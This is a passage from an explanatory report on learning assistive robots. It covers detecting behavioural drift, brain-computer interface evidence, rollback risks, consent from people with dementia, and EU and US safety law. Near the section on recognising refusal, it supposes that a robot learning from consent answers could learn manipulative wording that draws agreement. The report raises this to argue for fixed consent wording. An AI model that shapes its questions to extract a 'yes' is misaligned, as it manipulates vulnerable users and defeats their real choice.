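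Day 50 is also late because the arm's fixed safety layer already stops the spoon 20 mm from his lips, and a 10 mm limit gives no warning before the arm reaches that point. A 4 mm limit would trigger on day 20. It would also interrupt the arm if he actually wanted the spoon 5 mm closer, but asking him takes only a few seconds.

The 10 mm limit has to be measured from the original baseline. If a technician made the current setting the new baseline every 30 days, the arm would move only 6 mm before each reset and would never trigger the limit.

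### Cumulative-sum detectors

A simple limit works for a setting because the software knows its exact value. Measurements of a person vary from day to day, and a limit tight enough to catch a small lasting change would also trigger on ordinary bad days. A cumulative-sum detector, or CUSUM, adds up small differences over time instead. After each measurement it applies this rule:

new score = the larger of 0 and (old score + z − k)

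- z is how far the measurement is above its usual level, in standard deviations (a measure of normal day-to-day variation).
- k is an allowance that the rule subtracts each time, so that small random differences don't build up.
- The detector raises an alarm when the score passes a threshold, h.

Suppose the hypothetical arm stops at its original 30 mm for the first bite of each day, and a camera times how long the man takes to reach the spoon. In the first month he averages 2.0 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.4 seconds. The designer sets k at 0.5 and h at 4.

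One bad day of 3.2 seconds gives a z of 3 and raises the score from 0 to 2.5. Five days at his usual speed bring it back to 0. If he slows permanently to an average of 2.4 seconds, z averages 1 and the score rises by about 0.5 a day, passing the threshold after about eight days even if no single day looks unusual.

The threshold determines how long the detector takes to flag drift and how often it raises a false alarm. These approximate figures assume that his times are normally distributed and independent from one day to the next.

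| Threshold h | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if he slows by 0.4 seconds | Average delay if he slows by 0.2 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4 months | 6 days | 17 days |
| 4 | 11 months | 8 days | 27 days |
| 5 | 31 months | 10 days | 38 days |

Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 makes false alarms about eight times rarer, but it delays detection of the larger change by another four days and of the smaller one by another three weeks. A designer might accept frequent false alarms for a measurement linked to choking, while a longer delay does little harm for one linked to comfort.

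False alarms will be more common than in the table. A cold can slow him for a week, so his daily measurements are not independent. A robot that tracks five unrelated measurements with h at 4 would also raise a false alarm about every ten weeks, compared with every eleven months for a single measurement. Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, warn that staff may disable a system whose alerts disrupt their work, and recommend counting false alarms per resident per day.

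An alarm also doesn't show what caused it. If the camera has slipped, the man may appear slower even though he hasn't changed, so someone should check the camera before calling the therapist.

### Evidence from brain-computer interfaces

The best long-term evidence on drift comes from brain-computer interfaces (BCIs), the technology behind brain-controlled robots. A few people have used BCIs at home for years while researchers tracked both the signals and the software. Most of this evidence comes from producing text and moving computer cursors rather than controlling robots.

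*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) describes a man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively destroys the nerve cells controlling movement. He joined the trial in 2023, aged 45, and surgeons placed 256 electrodes in the area of his brain that controls speech movements. Software called a decoder turns his attempts to speak into text, and a second decoder lets him move a cursor. He used the system for more than 3,800 hours, communicated over 183,000 sentences and kept a full-time job.

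Card and colleagues describe this as near-daily home use over 19 months. By their day counts, use became near-daily once his carers could start the system without a researcher. He used it on 80 of the 256 days before that and on 364 of the 397 days (about 13 months) after.

The speech decoder kept learning in the background, mainly from labels its user provided. After each sentence, he could correct the text, and he then rated it as correct, one word wrong, mostly correct or incorrect. The decoder trained on sentences he had confirmed and on prompted sentences, whose correct words were already known. Each new sentence had a one-in-three chance of going into a test set instead of the training data, and the software kept an update only if it improved results on the test set. He estimated that he pressed the wrong rating on fewer than 1% of sentences, though the researchers could not check this.

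Recalibration took him little time. For speech, he chose each morning whether to read prompted sentences aloud, and read between 0 and 20. Calibrating the cursor averaged 16.9 minutes a day with the first decoder and 9.2 minutes with a later one, which usually gave him control within the first minute. His carers also needed about 20 minutes to connect and start the equipment.

The man began by voicing his words and later switched to mouthing them silently, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute, but in tests word accuracy was above 99% when he voiced the words and 96.5% when he mouthed them. A supervisor who looked only at accuracy might have mistaken the switch for a decline and tried to reverse it, even though the man had chosen it.

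Some decoders can go for a while without updates. In *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* (2023), another man with ALS used a limited set of spoken commands to control devices for three months without recalibration. In *Cell* in 2025, Natraj and colleagues described a paralysed man who controlled a robotic arm over several months. The activity patterns for his imagined movements shifted slightly from day to day but kept their relation to one another, and a decoder trained on many days of data could allow for the shift. This suggests that software can sometimes handle drift by learning its usual range in advance instead of updating continually.

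In the longest record, the person's own abilities declined. Vansteensel, Leinders and colleagues (2024), in *Longevity of a Brain-Computer Interface for Amyotrophic Lateral Sclerosis*, followed a woman who used the interface at home for almost seven years. She could produce a click by attempting to move her hand, and she used it mostly to call a carer. For more than three years she had no other way to get a carer's attention. After about six years the clicks became less accurate, and her carers grew unsure whether she meant to call them, first at night and later also during the day.

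Throughout those years, the researchers had her repeat the same three tasks: resting, trying to tap her fingers, and having her hand stroked with a brush. The signal from trying to tap faded to almost nothing, but the response to the brush stayed strong on the same electrodes until she stopped using the system at home, which made a hardware fault unlikely. Brain scans eight years apart also showed that tissue as a share of tissue and fluid had fallen by 0.13 (from 0.85 to 0.72) on the side without the implant, compared with about 0.03 in healthy ageing.

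Vansteensel and colleagues concluded that the disease had probably made the interface ineffective, though failing attention or thinking could also have contributed. Adding signals from a second pair of electrodes did not restore reliable control. Retraining can adapt a decoder to a signal that has moved or changed shape, but it can't recover a signal the person no longer produces.

### How far this evidence reaches

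The Card, Vansteensel and three-month studies each followed one person. *Toward Robust, Reproducible, and Widely Accessible Intracranial Speech Brain-Computer Interfaces* (He, Siok and Wang, 2026) treats single-participant studies as evidence that a method can work for that participant. The three studies can't show how often drift would make the same method fail in other people. Both long-term users also had committed carers and a research team supporting them.

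Studies with more people are shorter and usually replay old recordings. Haxel and colleagues tested nine sets of scalp recordings. Updating the decoder with the right answer after every attempt improved accuracy in nearly all their comparisons. Updating it without the right answer was less reliable, and in one case accuracy fell from 87% to 83%.

That result matters for assistive robots because they rarely receive correct labels. The man with the speech decoder could read a sentence and say whether it was what he meant, but the hypothetical feeding arm can find out which stopping distance its user really wants only by asking him. Asking occasionally would produce fewer labels than learning from every meal, but the labels would be much more accurate.

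### When a robot forgets

In *Continual Learning through Human-Robot Interaction* (Ayub, De Francesco and colleagues, 2023), sixty students taught household objects to a mobile robot over five sessions and rated it after each one. The robot used one of three learning methods, with 20 students assigned to each. One method trained only on the latest objects and overwrote much of what it had learned earlier. Another stored a separate summary of each object, and the third kept every image and retrained on all of them.

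With the method that forgot, average trust fell from 2.52 to 1.51 out of 5, mostly by the third session, and usability ratings fell from about 73 to 59 out of 100. Trust did not change significantly when the robot retrained on everything, and with stored summaries it was significantly lower than at the start in only one session. But trust was fairly low even with the two methods that remembered more, averaging 2.86 and 2.67 across all sessions.

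It is reasonable for users to trust a robot less when it gets worse, but forgetting is more dangerous when nobody notices it. In later sessions, many students tested the forgetful robot mostly on new objects, and in their tests it was about as accurate as the robot with stored summaries. Similarly, if a feeding arm practises with a fork every day, a household may not discover that it has become worse with a cup until someone wants a drink.

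These students were 18 to 37 years old, and Ayub and colleagues hoped to repeat the study with older adults. In a 2024 paper on how the students taught in these sessions, the team reported that few ever retaught an object from an earlier session, which suggests that users won't reliably correct the robot's forgetting themselves. In October 2026, Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues still listed safe adaptation from the small amounts of data available in a home as an open problem.

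Keeping old examples reduces forgetting but slows retraining and can compromise privacy. By the fifth session, retraining on every image took 20 to 30 seconds, compared with less than one second for the method that stored summaries. In a home, the old examples may include recordings of someone eating or washing.

Wimpff and colleagues argue that forgetting doesn't matter when decoding brain signals, because a person's old patterns won't return. That may hold for someone steadily learning a new skill, but it fits less well with a person whose dexterity depends on when they last took their medication, since this morning's pattern may come back tomorrow. The study's own results also support keeping old data. Among decoders that built on earlier versions, those trained on all previous sessions reached 78.8% accuracy in telling left from right, compared with 76.9% for those trained only on the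 latest session.

### Budgets, reference tasks and logs

Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues ask makers to publish "adaptation budgets", but they don't define the term or suggest a size. A workable definition is how far a robot's behaviour may move from its baseline before a person has to review it. The 10 mm limit on stopping distance is one example.

Settings also need a combined limit, because small changes can add up. The hypothetical feeding arm is allowed to lengthen its pause from 12 to 25 seconds and slow its approach from 8 to 5 cm per second. Suppose it now pauses for 18 seconds and approaches at 6 cm per second. It has used 46% (6/13) of the allowed change in pause and 67% (2/3) of the allowed change in speed. Neither setting has reached its own limit, but the percentages add up to 113%, so a combined limit of 100% would already have triggered a review. The review would be useful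 because a man who needs longer pauses and a slower spoon may be finding it harder to eat.

Developers can measure drift in a robot's neural network by running the current and baseline versions on the same recorded situations and comparing the movements they produce. This is better than measuring how much the network's parameters have changed, which is a poor predictor of how differently the robot will act.

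When a robot has used up its budget, it should stop learning and keep working at its current settings, unless those settings are unsafe. A named person then decides whether to allow more change. The record should still show the total distance from the original baseline, or a series of small extensions will hide the drift just as the monthly resets did.

Reference tasks help that person find the cause. They have to stay the same over time, and the robot must never train on the results. The invented arm could have three:

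- Once a week, before a meal, it measures the distance to a dummy head in a known position, which tests the camera.
- After every update, it processes 50 recorded meals without moving, which tests whether the software has forgotten anything.
- For the first bite of each day, it stops at the original 30 mm, which tests how easily the man can still reach.

The daily test should end as soon as he has trouble reaching, and the arm should then return to his usual distance. Reference tasks also tend to be easier than daily life. Card and colleagues found that the speech decoder was less consistently accurate in conversation than with prompted sentences, so a good test result doesn't rule out problems at the table.

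A log should record the date of each change, the old and new values, the feedback that led to it, who gave that feedback and which software version was running, so that someone can reconstruct what happened. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also want the log to show when anyone turned learning on, paused it or reversed it, with separate permissions for residents, families and staff. For the drifting spoon, 50 logged changes of 0.2 mm, all in the same direction and none following a spoken request, would be a strong warning.

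Logs can intrude on private life. The woman with ALS asked that her home records leave out her messages, the applications she used and the interface's accuracy, so the researchers had to measure accuracy during visits. The man with the speech decoder could switch on a privacy mode that saved nothing. A robot can usually record how its own settings changed without keeping what the person said, and its reference tasks can supply some of the missing information.

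### Pause, reset and rollback

When learning is paused, the robot keeps working with its current settings. A pause is usually the right first step when the cause of the drift is unclear, because it prevents further change without taking help away. The robot can still become less suitable as its user changes, so a pause needs a review date.

A reset deletes what the robot has learned about a person and restores the settings it had on delivery. That makes sense when the robot gets a new user, or when the learned settings came from the wrong person. A rollback usually restores a more recent version, such as the one before the last update, so it keeps more of what the robot has learned.

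Anyone who rolls back the robot's learning also has to address what caused the drift. If the carer moves the spoon back to 30 mm but leaves the same learning rule running, and the man's neck continues to weaken, then 50 days later the arm will again stop at 20 mm.

The user should be able to pause the robot with a command that does not depend on the part that learns. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* suggests a similar arrangement, in which a simple, stable decoder starts the calibration of a more capable but less stable one. The invented arm could keep a fixed "stop" command that works even after an update has damaged the rest of its speech recognition.

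### When rollback causes harm

An earlier version of the robot's behaviour may no longer be safe if the person's condition has changed since it was in use. In the invented example, the arm stops 20 mm from the man's lips by day 50. Suppose he can now lean forward only 22 mm. The drift has hidden his weakness, but it has also let him keep eating. Rolling the arm back to a stopping distance of 30 mm would leave the food 8 mm out of reach, and he can't pull the spoon towards him.

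Rollback can also cause trouble for someone whose health hasn't changed. If the arm has slowed from 8 to 6 cm per second over several months, he may have learned to open his mouth in time with it. Restoring the old speed would bring the spoon towards him a third faster than he expects. The earlier behaviour may not feel familiar to the woman with dementia, so restoring it would be another change for her to get used to.

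Wimpff and colleagues tested successive versions of each person's decoder on recordings from 61 people, who had taken part in 7 to 11 sessions. On average, the latest version did best in later sessions. Choosing the best version for each person and session with hindsight would have raised accuracy by only 0.7 to 1.7 percentage points. Returning to an earlier version would therefore rarely have helped much, though the averages may hide individuals for whom an update went badly. The people had never used these decoders, so they had no chance to adapt to them. In daily use, where people can adapt to the latest version, going back could do more harm than these results suggest.

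The risk is greatest when the person also relies on the robot or interface to object. If a rollback had failed while the woman with ALS depended on her interface, she could not have called anyone to report it. Before changing such a device, carers need to agree on another way for the person to signal a problem. After a rollback, they need to stay until they know the older version works.

For the invented feeding arm, the response depends on what the reference tasks show.

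| Finding | First response | Use of rollback |
|---|---|---|
| The camera places the dummy head 5 mm too far away | Stop the arm, have a carer feed him and repair the camera | Afterwards, to remove anything the arm learned from the wrong distances |
| A new update mishandles recorded meals that the previous version handled well | Stop the arm until the older version is running | At once, with a carer present for the next meal |
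| He takes longer to reach a spoon at 30 mm | Pause learning, keep the current distance if it is still safe and tell the therapist | Not until the therapist has checked his reach and swallowing |
| He and the arm have adapted to each other, and his health is unchanged | Pause learning and ask whether he is comfortable | Only if he wants it, in steps of 1 or 2 mm, with the current version saved in case he wants it back |

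## Obtaining consent to a robot that will change

A signature on the day of delivery is not enough to establish consent to a robot that will change. When the woman with the hypothetical exercise robot agreed to have it, it had not yet learned anything about her. She also may not remember that there was an earlier version, while the man with the hypothetical feeding arm can say whether he wants an earlier version of it back.

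### What makes consent valid

Consent is valid when a person has the relevant information, understands it, agrees without pressure and has the capacity to decide. *Informed consent in dementia research* describes three steps: telling people what they need to know, discussing their questions, and asking them, or a proxy who decides on their behalf, for formal agreement.

Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision. In Northern Ireland, according to the UK Supreme Court's *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland* (2026), the legal test is whether someone can understand, retain, appreciate, use and weigh the relevant information, and communicate a decision. Someone who cannot do all of this lacks capacity only if the cause is an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain. The test in England and Wales is materially the same, and a person there who can retain the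 information only briefly may still have capacity. The woman could therefore make a valid decision at breakfast and forget it by lunch.

The charity Mind explains in *Mental Capacity Act 2005* that capacity can vary with the time and the type of decision. *Development and pilot validation of a European ethical framework for decision-making*, a 2026 framework for dementia care, adds that neither a diagnosis nor a memory test score shows whether someone is competent. The woman may be able to decide whether she wants a robot in her living room but not understand what it means for a company to train software on her recordings. She may also decide better in the morning, since many people with dementia become more confused and anxious late in the day. *Implications of Public Disclosure of Personal Information in a Mobile Alert App* recommends assessing people when they are least confused.

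Some ethicists would also require more capacity for riskier decisions. Tamir (2025), in *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots*, suggests that companionship and monitoring by a robot might count as low-risk, but a humanlike robot could require more capacity because the person must understand that it is a machine. On this risk-based view, agreeing to the feeding arm would require more capacity than agreeing to the exercise robot, because a spoon can injure or choke someone.

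### Agreeing to behaviour that does not exist yet

The maker of a learning robot can't show people how it will behave later, because that depends on feedback nobody has given yet. If the robot's software were locked, a person could watch it work and agree to what they saw.

Limiting what the robot can learn makes this problem much smaller, because a person can consent to a range of settings. The hypothetical feeding arm can change only its pause, approach speed and stopping distance. Each has a minimum and a maximum, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 extreme combinations, and the man could try them all over a few meals. Ten such settings would give 1,024 combinations. A control policy that retrains itself has no list of extremes to try, so nobody can give well-informed consent to everything it might do.

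The other difficulty is that a person may lose capacity while the robot is learning. By the time the exercise robot has changed enough for the woman to have an opinion about it, she may no longer be able to reconsider her decision. She can prepare by writing down her wishes while she still has capacity. Because she can't foresee particular settings, the statement will be more useful if it covers what matters to her, such as walking to the garden, and what she would never accept, such as strangers watching recordings of her.

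### Four separate permissions

*Consent Chain Degradation in Embodied Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) cites earlier work showing that consent to a robot involves touch, distance and gaze, and that researchers often confuse physical privacy with information privacy. Asking for a single signature encourages this confusion. At least four decisions need separate answers.

| Permission | What the person agrees to | What should remain if they refuse |
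|---|---|---|
| To use the robot | Its presence, movement and any touch | The same help from a person or a simpler device |
| To record data | What the sensors store, for how long and who sees it | The task, using live readings that the robot does not keep |
| To let it adapt to them | Changes within a stated range, based on their feedback | The task, with fixed settings |
| To pool data | Use of their data to change other people's robots | Everything else, including adaptation in their own home |

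Adaptation requires storing some data, but often very little. The hypothetical exercise robot chose between two prompt times by keeping one score for each, and it didn't need to keep any video. Pooling a user's data with other people's mainly benefits those other people, so a manufacturer should never make it a condition of receiving help.

Data protection law also treats consent to data use separately from consent to care. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), explicit consent is one of several grounds for using health data, and a person can withdraw it at any time. If a care provider relies on another ground, such as the need to provide care, refusing consent may not stop the recording. Buyers should ask which ground the maker relies on for each use of the data. In the United States, the main health privacy law, HIPAA, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors,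 so it may not cover a companion robot that a family buys directly.

### What studies with dementia patients have done

Dinesen, Hansen and colleagues (2022), in *Use of a Social Robot (LOVOT) for Persons With Dementia*, tested a wheeled companion robot whose personality can change as it gets to know its user. The participants were 42 residents of three Danish nursing homes. Some signed the consent form themselves, but for most of them a spouse, son or daughter signed as guardian. The regional ethics committee said the study did not need its approval because LOVOT was not a medical device and the project involved no new treatment. The researchers kept the robots offline because of the GDPR and to avoid storing data on the maker's server in Japan. Residents could therefore use the robot without sharing data with its maker, but the paper does not describe a separate decision about letting the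 robot's personality change.

*Positive Emotional Responses to Socially Assistive Robots in People With Dementia* (Otaka, Osawa and colleagues, 2024), a study in Japan, based consent on the Clinical Dementia Rating, which runs from 0 (no dementia) to 3 (severe). Residents rated 0 or 1 gave their own consent. For those rated 2 or 3, the family consented, and the researchers also explained the study to the resident in plain language and asked for their approval. Each of the 29 residents experienced three robots in three ways each, for about 30 seconds at a time, or about four and a half minutes in total. That was too short for the question of long-term learning to arise.

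Guardians signed for most participants in the Danish study, although its entry criteria specified mild dementia. In the Japanese study, a resident with mild dementia would have signed for themselves. Neither arrangement settles whether agreeing to meet a robot includes agreeing to let it change, or by how much. Neither covers what happens when someone's rating moves from 1 to 2 after the robot has been learning for months. A relative would take over future decisions, but someone would still have to decide whether the robot may keep what it learned under the person's own permission.

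Casey, Barrett and colleagues (2020), in *The Perceptions of People with Dementia and Key Stakeholders*, came closer to a method for robots that learn. Their robot, MARIO, had a music program that refined its choices as people used it. All 38 participants with dementia, in Ireland, Italy and the UK, gave their own consent after professionals had checked their capacity, and the researchers asked for consent again before each interaction. Two participants' memory-test scores indicated severe dementia, which supports assessing whether a person can make a specific decision rather than judging capacity by the stage of the disease. The team also planned how to end people's time with the robot. But a researcher supervised the sessions, so the study doesn't show how to renew consent when the robot and its user are alone.

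*Co-STAR* (2026) placed a robot for a week in the homes of nine people with dementia who had the capacity to consent. Their partners supported the decision where applicable. The researchers asked participants to use the robot daily, but they completed 31 sessions in total, about half the number expected from daily use. One 98-year-old man never used it. Low use may reflect a technical fault, forgetfulness or a change of mind, so someone needs to ask which it is.

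### When someone who agreed pushes the robot away

Suppose the woman had capacity in spring, when she agreed to use the hypothetical exercise robot and let it adapt. By autumn it prompts her an hour earlier, in different words, and repeats each prompt up to three times. One morning she steps forward and pushes it away. She may be refusing the exercise, the new hour, the repetition or the robot itself.

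With proxy consent, her husband could decide for her if she now lacks capacity. Under Tamir's approach, he would follow her earlier statements, her values and her best interests. He might recall that she wanted to keep walking to the garden, and so allow the prompts to continue. This makes one person clearly responsible, but the robot also gives him a rest, and his permission doesn't explain why she pushed the robot. *A Dashboard for Managing an Ecosystem and People With Dementia*, the plan for a study in Italy, the Netherlands and Taiwan, puts the will of the person with dementia above the family's. Under that rule, he could let the robot ask again another day, but not continue despite her refusal.

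Supported decision-making would keep the decision with her. It comes from Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, which recognises disabled people's legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In *General comment No. 1* (2014), the committee that monitors the convention rejects capacity tests as grounds for taking decisions away from people, arguing that they discriminate against disabled people and wrongly presume that an assessor can know how someone's mind works. A supporter would try to find out what the push meant, perhaps by showing her the robot with its old and new timing and asking her to point to the one she prefers. If her wishes remained unclear after significant effort, the supporter would follow the "best interpretation of will and preferences" rather than a judgement of her best interests. She would also keep the right to take risks, including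 the risk of giving up exercise.

This approach makes the best use of her push as evidence of what she wants. It is harder to apply when the signs conflict, for instance if she pushes the robot away but smiles at the video. Another person then has to interpret her wishes, and the result may look much like a careful proxy decision. The committee nonetheless wants countries to abolish substitute decision-making altogether, and made a recommendation of this kind to North Korea in 2025 (compiled in International Disability Alliance, 2025).

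Relational autonomy starts from the idea that people form their values through their relationships, so those close to them can help preserve those values. Kropf (2025), in *Relational Autonomy, Dementia, and AI-Based Care Robots*, argues that relatives can convey the preferences of a person's earlier self, provided they set aside their own goals and can justify the decision. If the husband explained that his wife had always hated being hurried, the therapist might drop the repeated prompts and keep the exercise. It would not be enough for him to say that exercise is healthy. However, relying on her earlier preferences may override her current wishes, even if she is pushing the robot away. Kropf also discusses robots only in early dementia, when people can still largely communicate, so the paper gives less guidance for later stages.

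Process consent means asking for agreement at each encounter. The push would end that morning's session, and the robot would ask again the next day. This suits someone whose wishes and understanding vary, but like a limit on each daily update, it can miss gradual change. She might accept a slightly different robot every morning and never get the chance to judge the total change since spring. Frequent questions can also wear a person down.

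None of these approaches gives the robot a good reason to continue that morning. For later decisions, they work best together. The robot should ask before each session, and a supporter should help the woman decide about larger changes, using what her relatives know about her as evidence. A proxy should decide only what she can't decide even with support. *Somebody That I Used to Know* (Kubota, Pourebadi et al., 2021) similarly reports a recommendation to combine a person's own consent, their advance wishes and proxy decisions, and notes that there is no standard procedure for obtaining consent from people with dementia.

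In June 2026, the UK Supreme Court gave some legal weight to a person's present feelings. It held that people who lack capacity to decide about their care and residence may still give or withhold valid consent to confinement, if they are aware enough of their situation to show whether they are happy with it. The code of practice before the court required more than "mere acquiescence", and the court said nobody should infer consent where there is serious doubt. The ruling doesn't cover robots or data, but the same caution makes sense when a robot's user simply stops objecting.

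### Showing the changes before asking

*Effectiveness of a Dyadic Technology–Enhanced Home-Based Horticultural Therapy on Psychosocial Well-Being*, a pilot study in Hong Kong, let people with dementia watch a demonstration and try some of the activities before signing, and included only those who still wanted to take part. A demonstration of a learning robot should include the extremes of what it may learn. The woman could see the exercise robot ask once and then three times, and the man could try the shortest and longest pauses with an empty spoon. A carer or therapist should then ask them to say or show what might change, because a nod doesn't prove that they understood.

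The robot's owner and user should also agree in advance which changes need fresh consent. The examples below use the two invented robots.

| Change | Example | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Within the range the person tried | The pause grows from 12 to 15 seconds | An entry in the log and a mention at the next review |
| Outside that range | Exercise prompts move to the afternoon | A demonstration and fresh consent |
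| A new kind of behaviour | The arm starts wiping the man's mouth | A demonstration and fresh consent to use it |
| A new sensor or a longer storage period | A camera checks whether the woman stands up | Fresh consent to recording from everyone it may film |
| Data leaves the home to train other robots | The maker asks for recordings of meals | Separate consent to pooling |

A message saying that the software has changed, which US device rules may call for, informs the user but doesn't ask for agreement.

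### Recognising refusal

People who can't give legally valid consent can still give assent, which *Behaviour-directed interventions for problematic person transfer situations in two dementia care dyads* defines as agreement in words or a non-verbal sign of willingness to cooperate. Refusal of this kind is called dissent. In that Swedish study, researchers asked for assent around the time of each video recording. They excluded anyone who seemed displeased, anxious or agitated, or whose expressions nobody could interpret. In *Use of dementia care technologies to increase engagement*, staff on a dementia ward looked for assent and dissent in people's words, faces and body language.

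Dissent deserves more weight than assent when a person tends to be agreeable. Suppose the woman says "no" on 20% of mornings if she no longer wants the robot and on 5% if she still does. A "no" favours "doesn't want it" by 4 to 1 (0.20 / 0.05). A "yes" favours "wants it" by only about 1.2 to 1 (0.95 / 0.80), so it takes about eight of them to cancel one "no". A robot that followed the more common answer would carry on even if she refused one morning in five.

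People who know the user should list her particular signs of distress and update the list as her condition changes. The robot can report these signs, but it should not decide whether she has capacity. It also should not learn from her answers to questions about consent, because it could learn which wording gets a "yes" and use that wording more often. The UN committee counts manipulation by a supporter as a sign of undue influence, and a robot could learn to manipulate her without anyone intending it. The consent question therefore needs wording that the robot's learning can't change.

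### Reviewing consent and turning learning off

The invented robots could have their first review after two weeks, then one every three months and after any hospital stay, marked change in health or repeated refusal. At each review, a therapist shows the person the robot's original and current behaviour, if both are still safe, and asks which they prefer. Even healthy adults often misjudged two consecutive runs, so asking people to compare from memory would be much less reliable.

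People must be able to refuse to let a robot learn from them without losing its help. If the man had to let the arm learn in order to eat, his agreement would hardly be voluntary. In *A single-blind, parallel-group randomised trial*, which tests therapy for anxiety in people with dementia or milder impairment, participants can withdraw without affecting their future care. A robot likewise needs a mode that performs the same task with fixed settings, costs nothing extra, and is easy for the user or a carer to turn on. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also ask for privacy controls that residents and staff can understand and reverse.

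Some robots will work less well in a non-learning mode. A brain-controlled robot, for example, may gradually lose accuracy. Instead of having it learn in the background, its maker could offer occasional recalibration that the user starts and can decline. *Exploration of Foundation Model-Based Robots in Patient and Elderly Care* (2026) recommends treating consent and data governance as design constraints from the start. A good non-learning mode would be difficult to add to a robot that had always depended on learning.

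### Other people in the home

The exercise robot's microphone also picks up the woman's husband, her visitors and any paid carer. Her permission doesn't cover them, and learning from their voices could give the robot false information about her.

*Mechanisms of impact and contextual aspects of a dementia special care unit* describes a workable rule from a study that did not involve robots. Observers obtained consent beforehand from residents and from anyone likely to interact with them. They did not record interactions with unexpected visitors or with anyone who had declined. A robot could follow the same rule by pausing both recording and learning when it detects an unfamiliar voice. But recognising familiar voices requires storing information about them, which some people may refuse. A visible "visitor" button would avoid the need to store this information, but it would only work if someone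 remembered to press it.

Care homes have to consider people who never chose to have a robot. In the dementia ward study, posters informed families about the research, but a resident who can't read or remember a poster hasn't consented. *Distributed agency in HRI* (Graf, Zarp-Falden and colleagues, 2024) tested a plant-watering robot in a home for people with dementia. Guardians gave consent, only residents could initiate contact, and staff could intervene. A learning robot in a shared room could likewise leave people alone until they approach it, and store nothing about those who don't. Paid workers also need a real choice about being recorded, since they may find it hard to refuse if their employer has bought the robot.

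### What withdrawal can remove

When someone withdraws permission, the robot can stop recording or learning immediately. Removing what it has already learned is harder, and the difficulty depends on where the robot stores it.

Deleting what one person's robot has learned is fairly simple if the learning consists of a few settings, because a reset restores the original values. But a reset carries the same risks as a rollback, so it may have to wait until a therapist has checked the person, with learning paused in the meantime. Deletion needs more care on robots that store conversations, because deleting a remark doesn't necessarily delete summaries or guesses based on it.

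Pooled learning is much harder to undo. Suppose a maker sets the starting pause for new feeding arms at 12 seconds, the average from 50 homes, and the man's own pause is 20 seconds. The maker can remove his contribution exactly:

new average = (50 × 12 − 20) / 49 ≈ 11.8 seconds

Developers cannot simply subtract one person's influence from a trained neural network. Training changes the network's parameters in many small steps, each of which depends on the steps before it, so one person's influence becomes mixed with everyone else's. The surest remedy is to retrain the network without that person's data, which may be slow and expensive. Even then, robots in other homes run the old version until they receive the new one.

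The GDPR gives people a right to have their data erased in some circumstances, including when they withdraw consent and the holder has no other legal ground to keep it. Withdrawal does not make earlier use of the data unlawful. *Personalized Intelligent Chatbot Based on AI-Generated Content Assists Memoir Writing*, a study of an AI tool for older people with cognitive impairment, calls for formal policies on keeping, accessing, revising and deleting data before long-term use.

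For a learning robot, such a policy should state separately what happens to recordings, local settings and shared models. A maker could hold new recordings for 30 days before using them in shared training, so anyone who changes their mind in that time can withdraw completely. After that, the maker should promise only what it can do, which may be to delete the recordings and not use them to train the next shared model.

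## Establishing which safety laws and standards apply

To sell a robot lawfully, the maker must comply with safety law, even if the user has consented. Which law applies depends first on the robot's intended purpose, the regulators' term for what the maker sells it to do, as shown by its labels, instructions and advertising.

The same hardware can fall under different laws depending on what its maker sells it for. A wheeled robot with a screen is a commercial service robot if it is sold to carry plates in restaurants, and a consumer product if it is sold to play videos at home. If the maker claims it will improve balance after a stroke, it becomes a medical device. The EU's Medical Device Regulation (MDR) also covers products that compensate for a disability, even if they don't treat it.

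Learning can move a robot into a different legal category. Suppose the invented exercise robot learned to judge from the woman's movements whether her dementia was getting worse. It might then be assessing a medical condition, and its maker would have to reconsider which law applied. Deciding in advance what a robot may learn helps keep it in its original category.

### Classifying the two invented robots

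The FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. It puts eating aids in Class I, and powered wheelchairs and powered leg exoskeletons in Class II. Most Class I devices can go on sale without FDA review. Class II devices usually need clearance, which requires the maker to show that the device is as safe and effective as one already on the market. For leg exoskeletons, the FDA also requires clinical testing and a training programme.

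The invented feeding arm is closest to an eating aid, but the FDA describes that category in terms of adapted utensils and similar aids. A device also loses its exemption from clearance if it works by a fundamentally different technology. A robotic arm that learns may use such a technology, so its maker should ask the FDA before relying on the exemption. If the exemption does apply, the arm could reach users without the FDA examining how it learns.

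EU classes run from I through IIa and IIb to III. Makers of most Class I devices assess their own products. Makers of higher-class devices need a notified body, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The feeding arm probably belongs in Class I. However, a separate rule puts powered devices that deliver substances to the body in Class IIa or above, and a regulator might count food as one of these substances.

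| Invented robot | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Feeding arm for a man with paralysis | Medical device, probably Class I | Medical device, probably Class I |
| Exercise robot sold to encourage activity | Consumer product, probably within the FDA's policy for low-risk wellness products | Consumer product and probably machinery |
| The same exercise robot sold to treat balance problems | Medical device, with a class that depends on the claim | Medical device, Class IIa if its software guides treatment |

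If the exercise robot is only a consumer product, no US agency approves it before sale. The Consumer Product Safety Commission can act against dangerous products, and makers must report serious hazards to it. In the EU, the General Product Safety Regulation covers what more specific laws do not. It requires makers to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities" and the risks to older and disabled consumers, but it sets no test for either.

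### The EU Machinery Regulation

On 20 January 2027, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, replaces a 2006 directive. It covers most products with powered moving parts. It excludes household appliances that fall under EU electrical or radio equipment law, but the exercise robot does not cook or clean, so its maker should probably assume that the Machinery Regulation applies. It also excludes research machinery for temporary use in laboratories, but a university that puts a robot in someone's home should not count on that exclusion.

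Most makers of machinery can assess their own products, but they need a notified body if a system with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" ensures a safety function, meaning one that protects people from a risk. The notified body assesses only that system. The European Union's reasons, given in the law's recitals, are that such systems depend on data, are hard to inspect, act with some autonomy and connect to other systems, all of which can make harm more likely and more serious.

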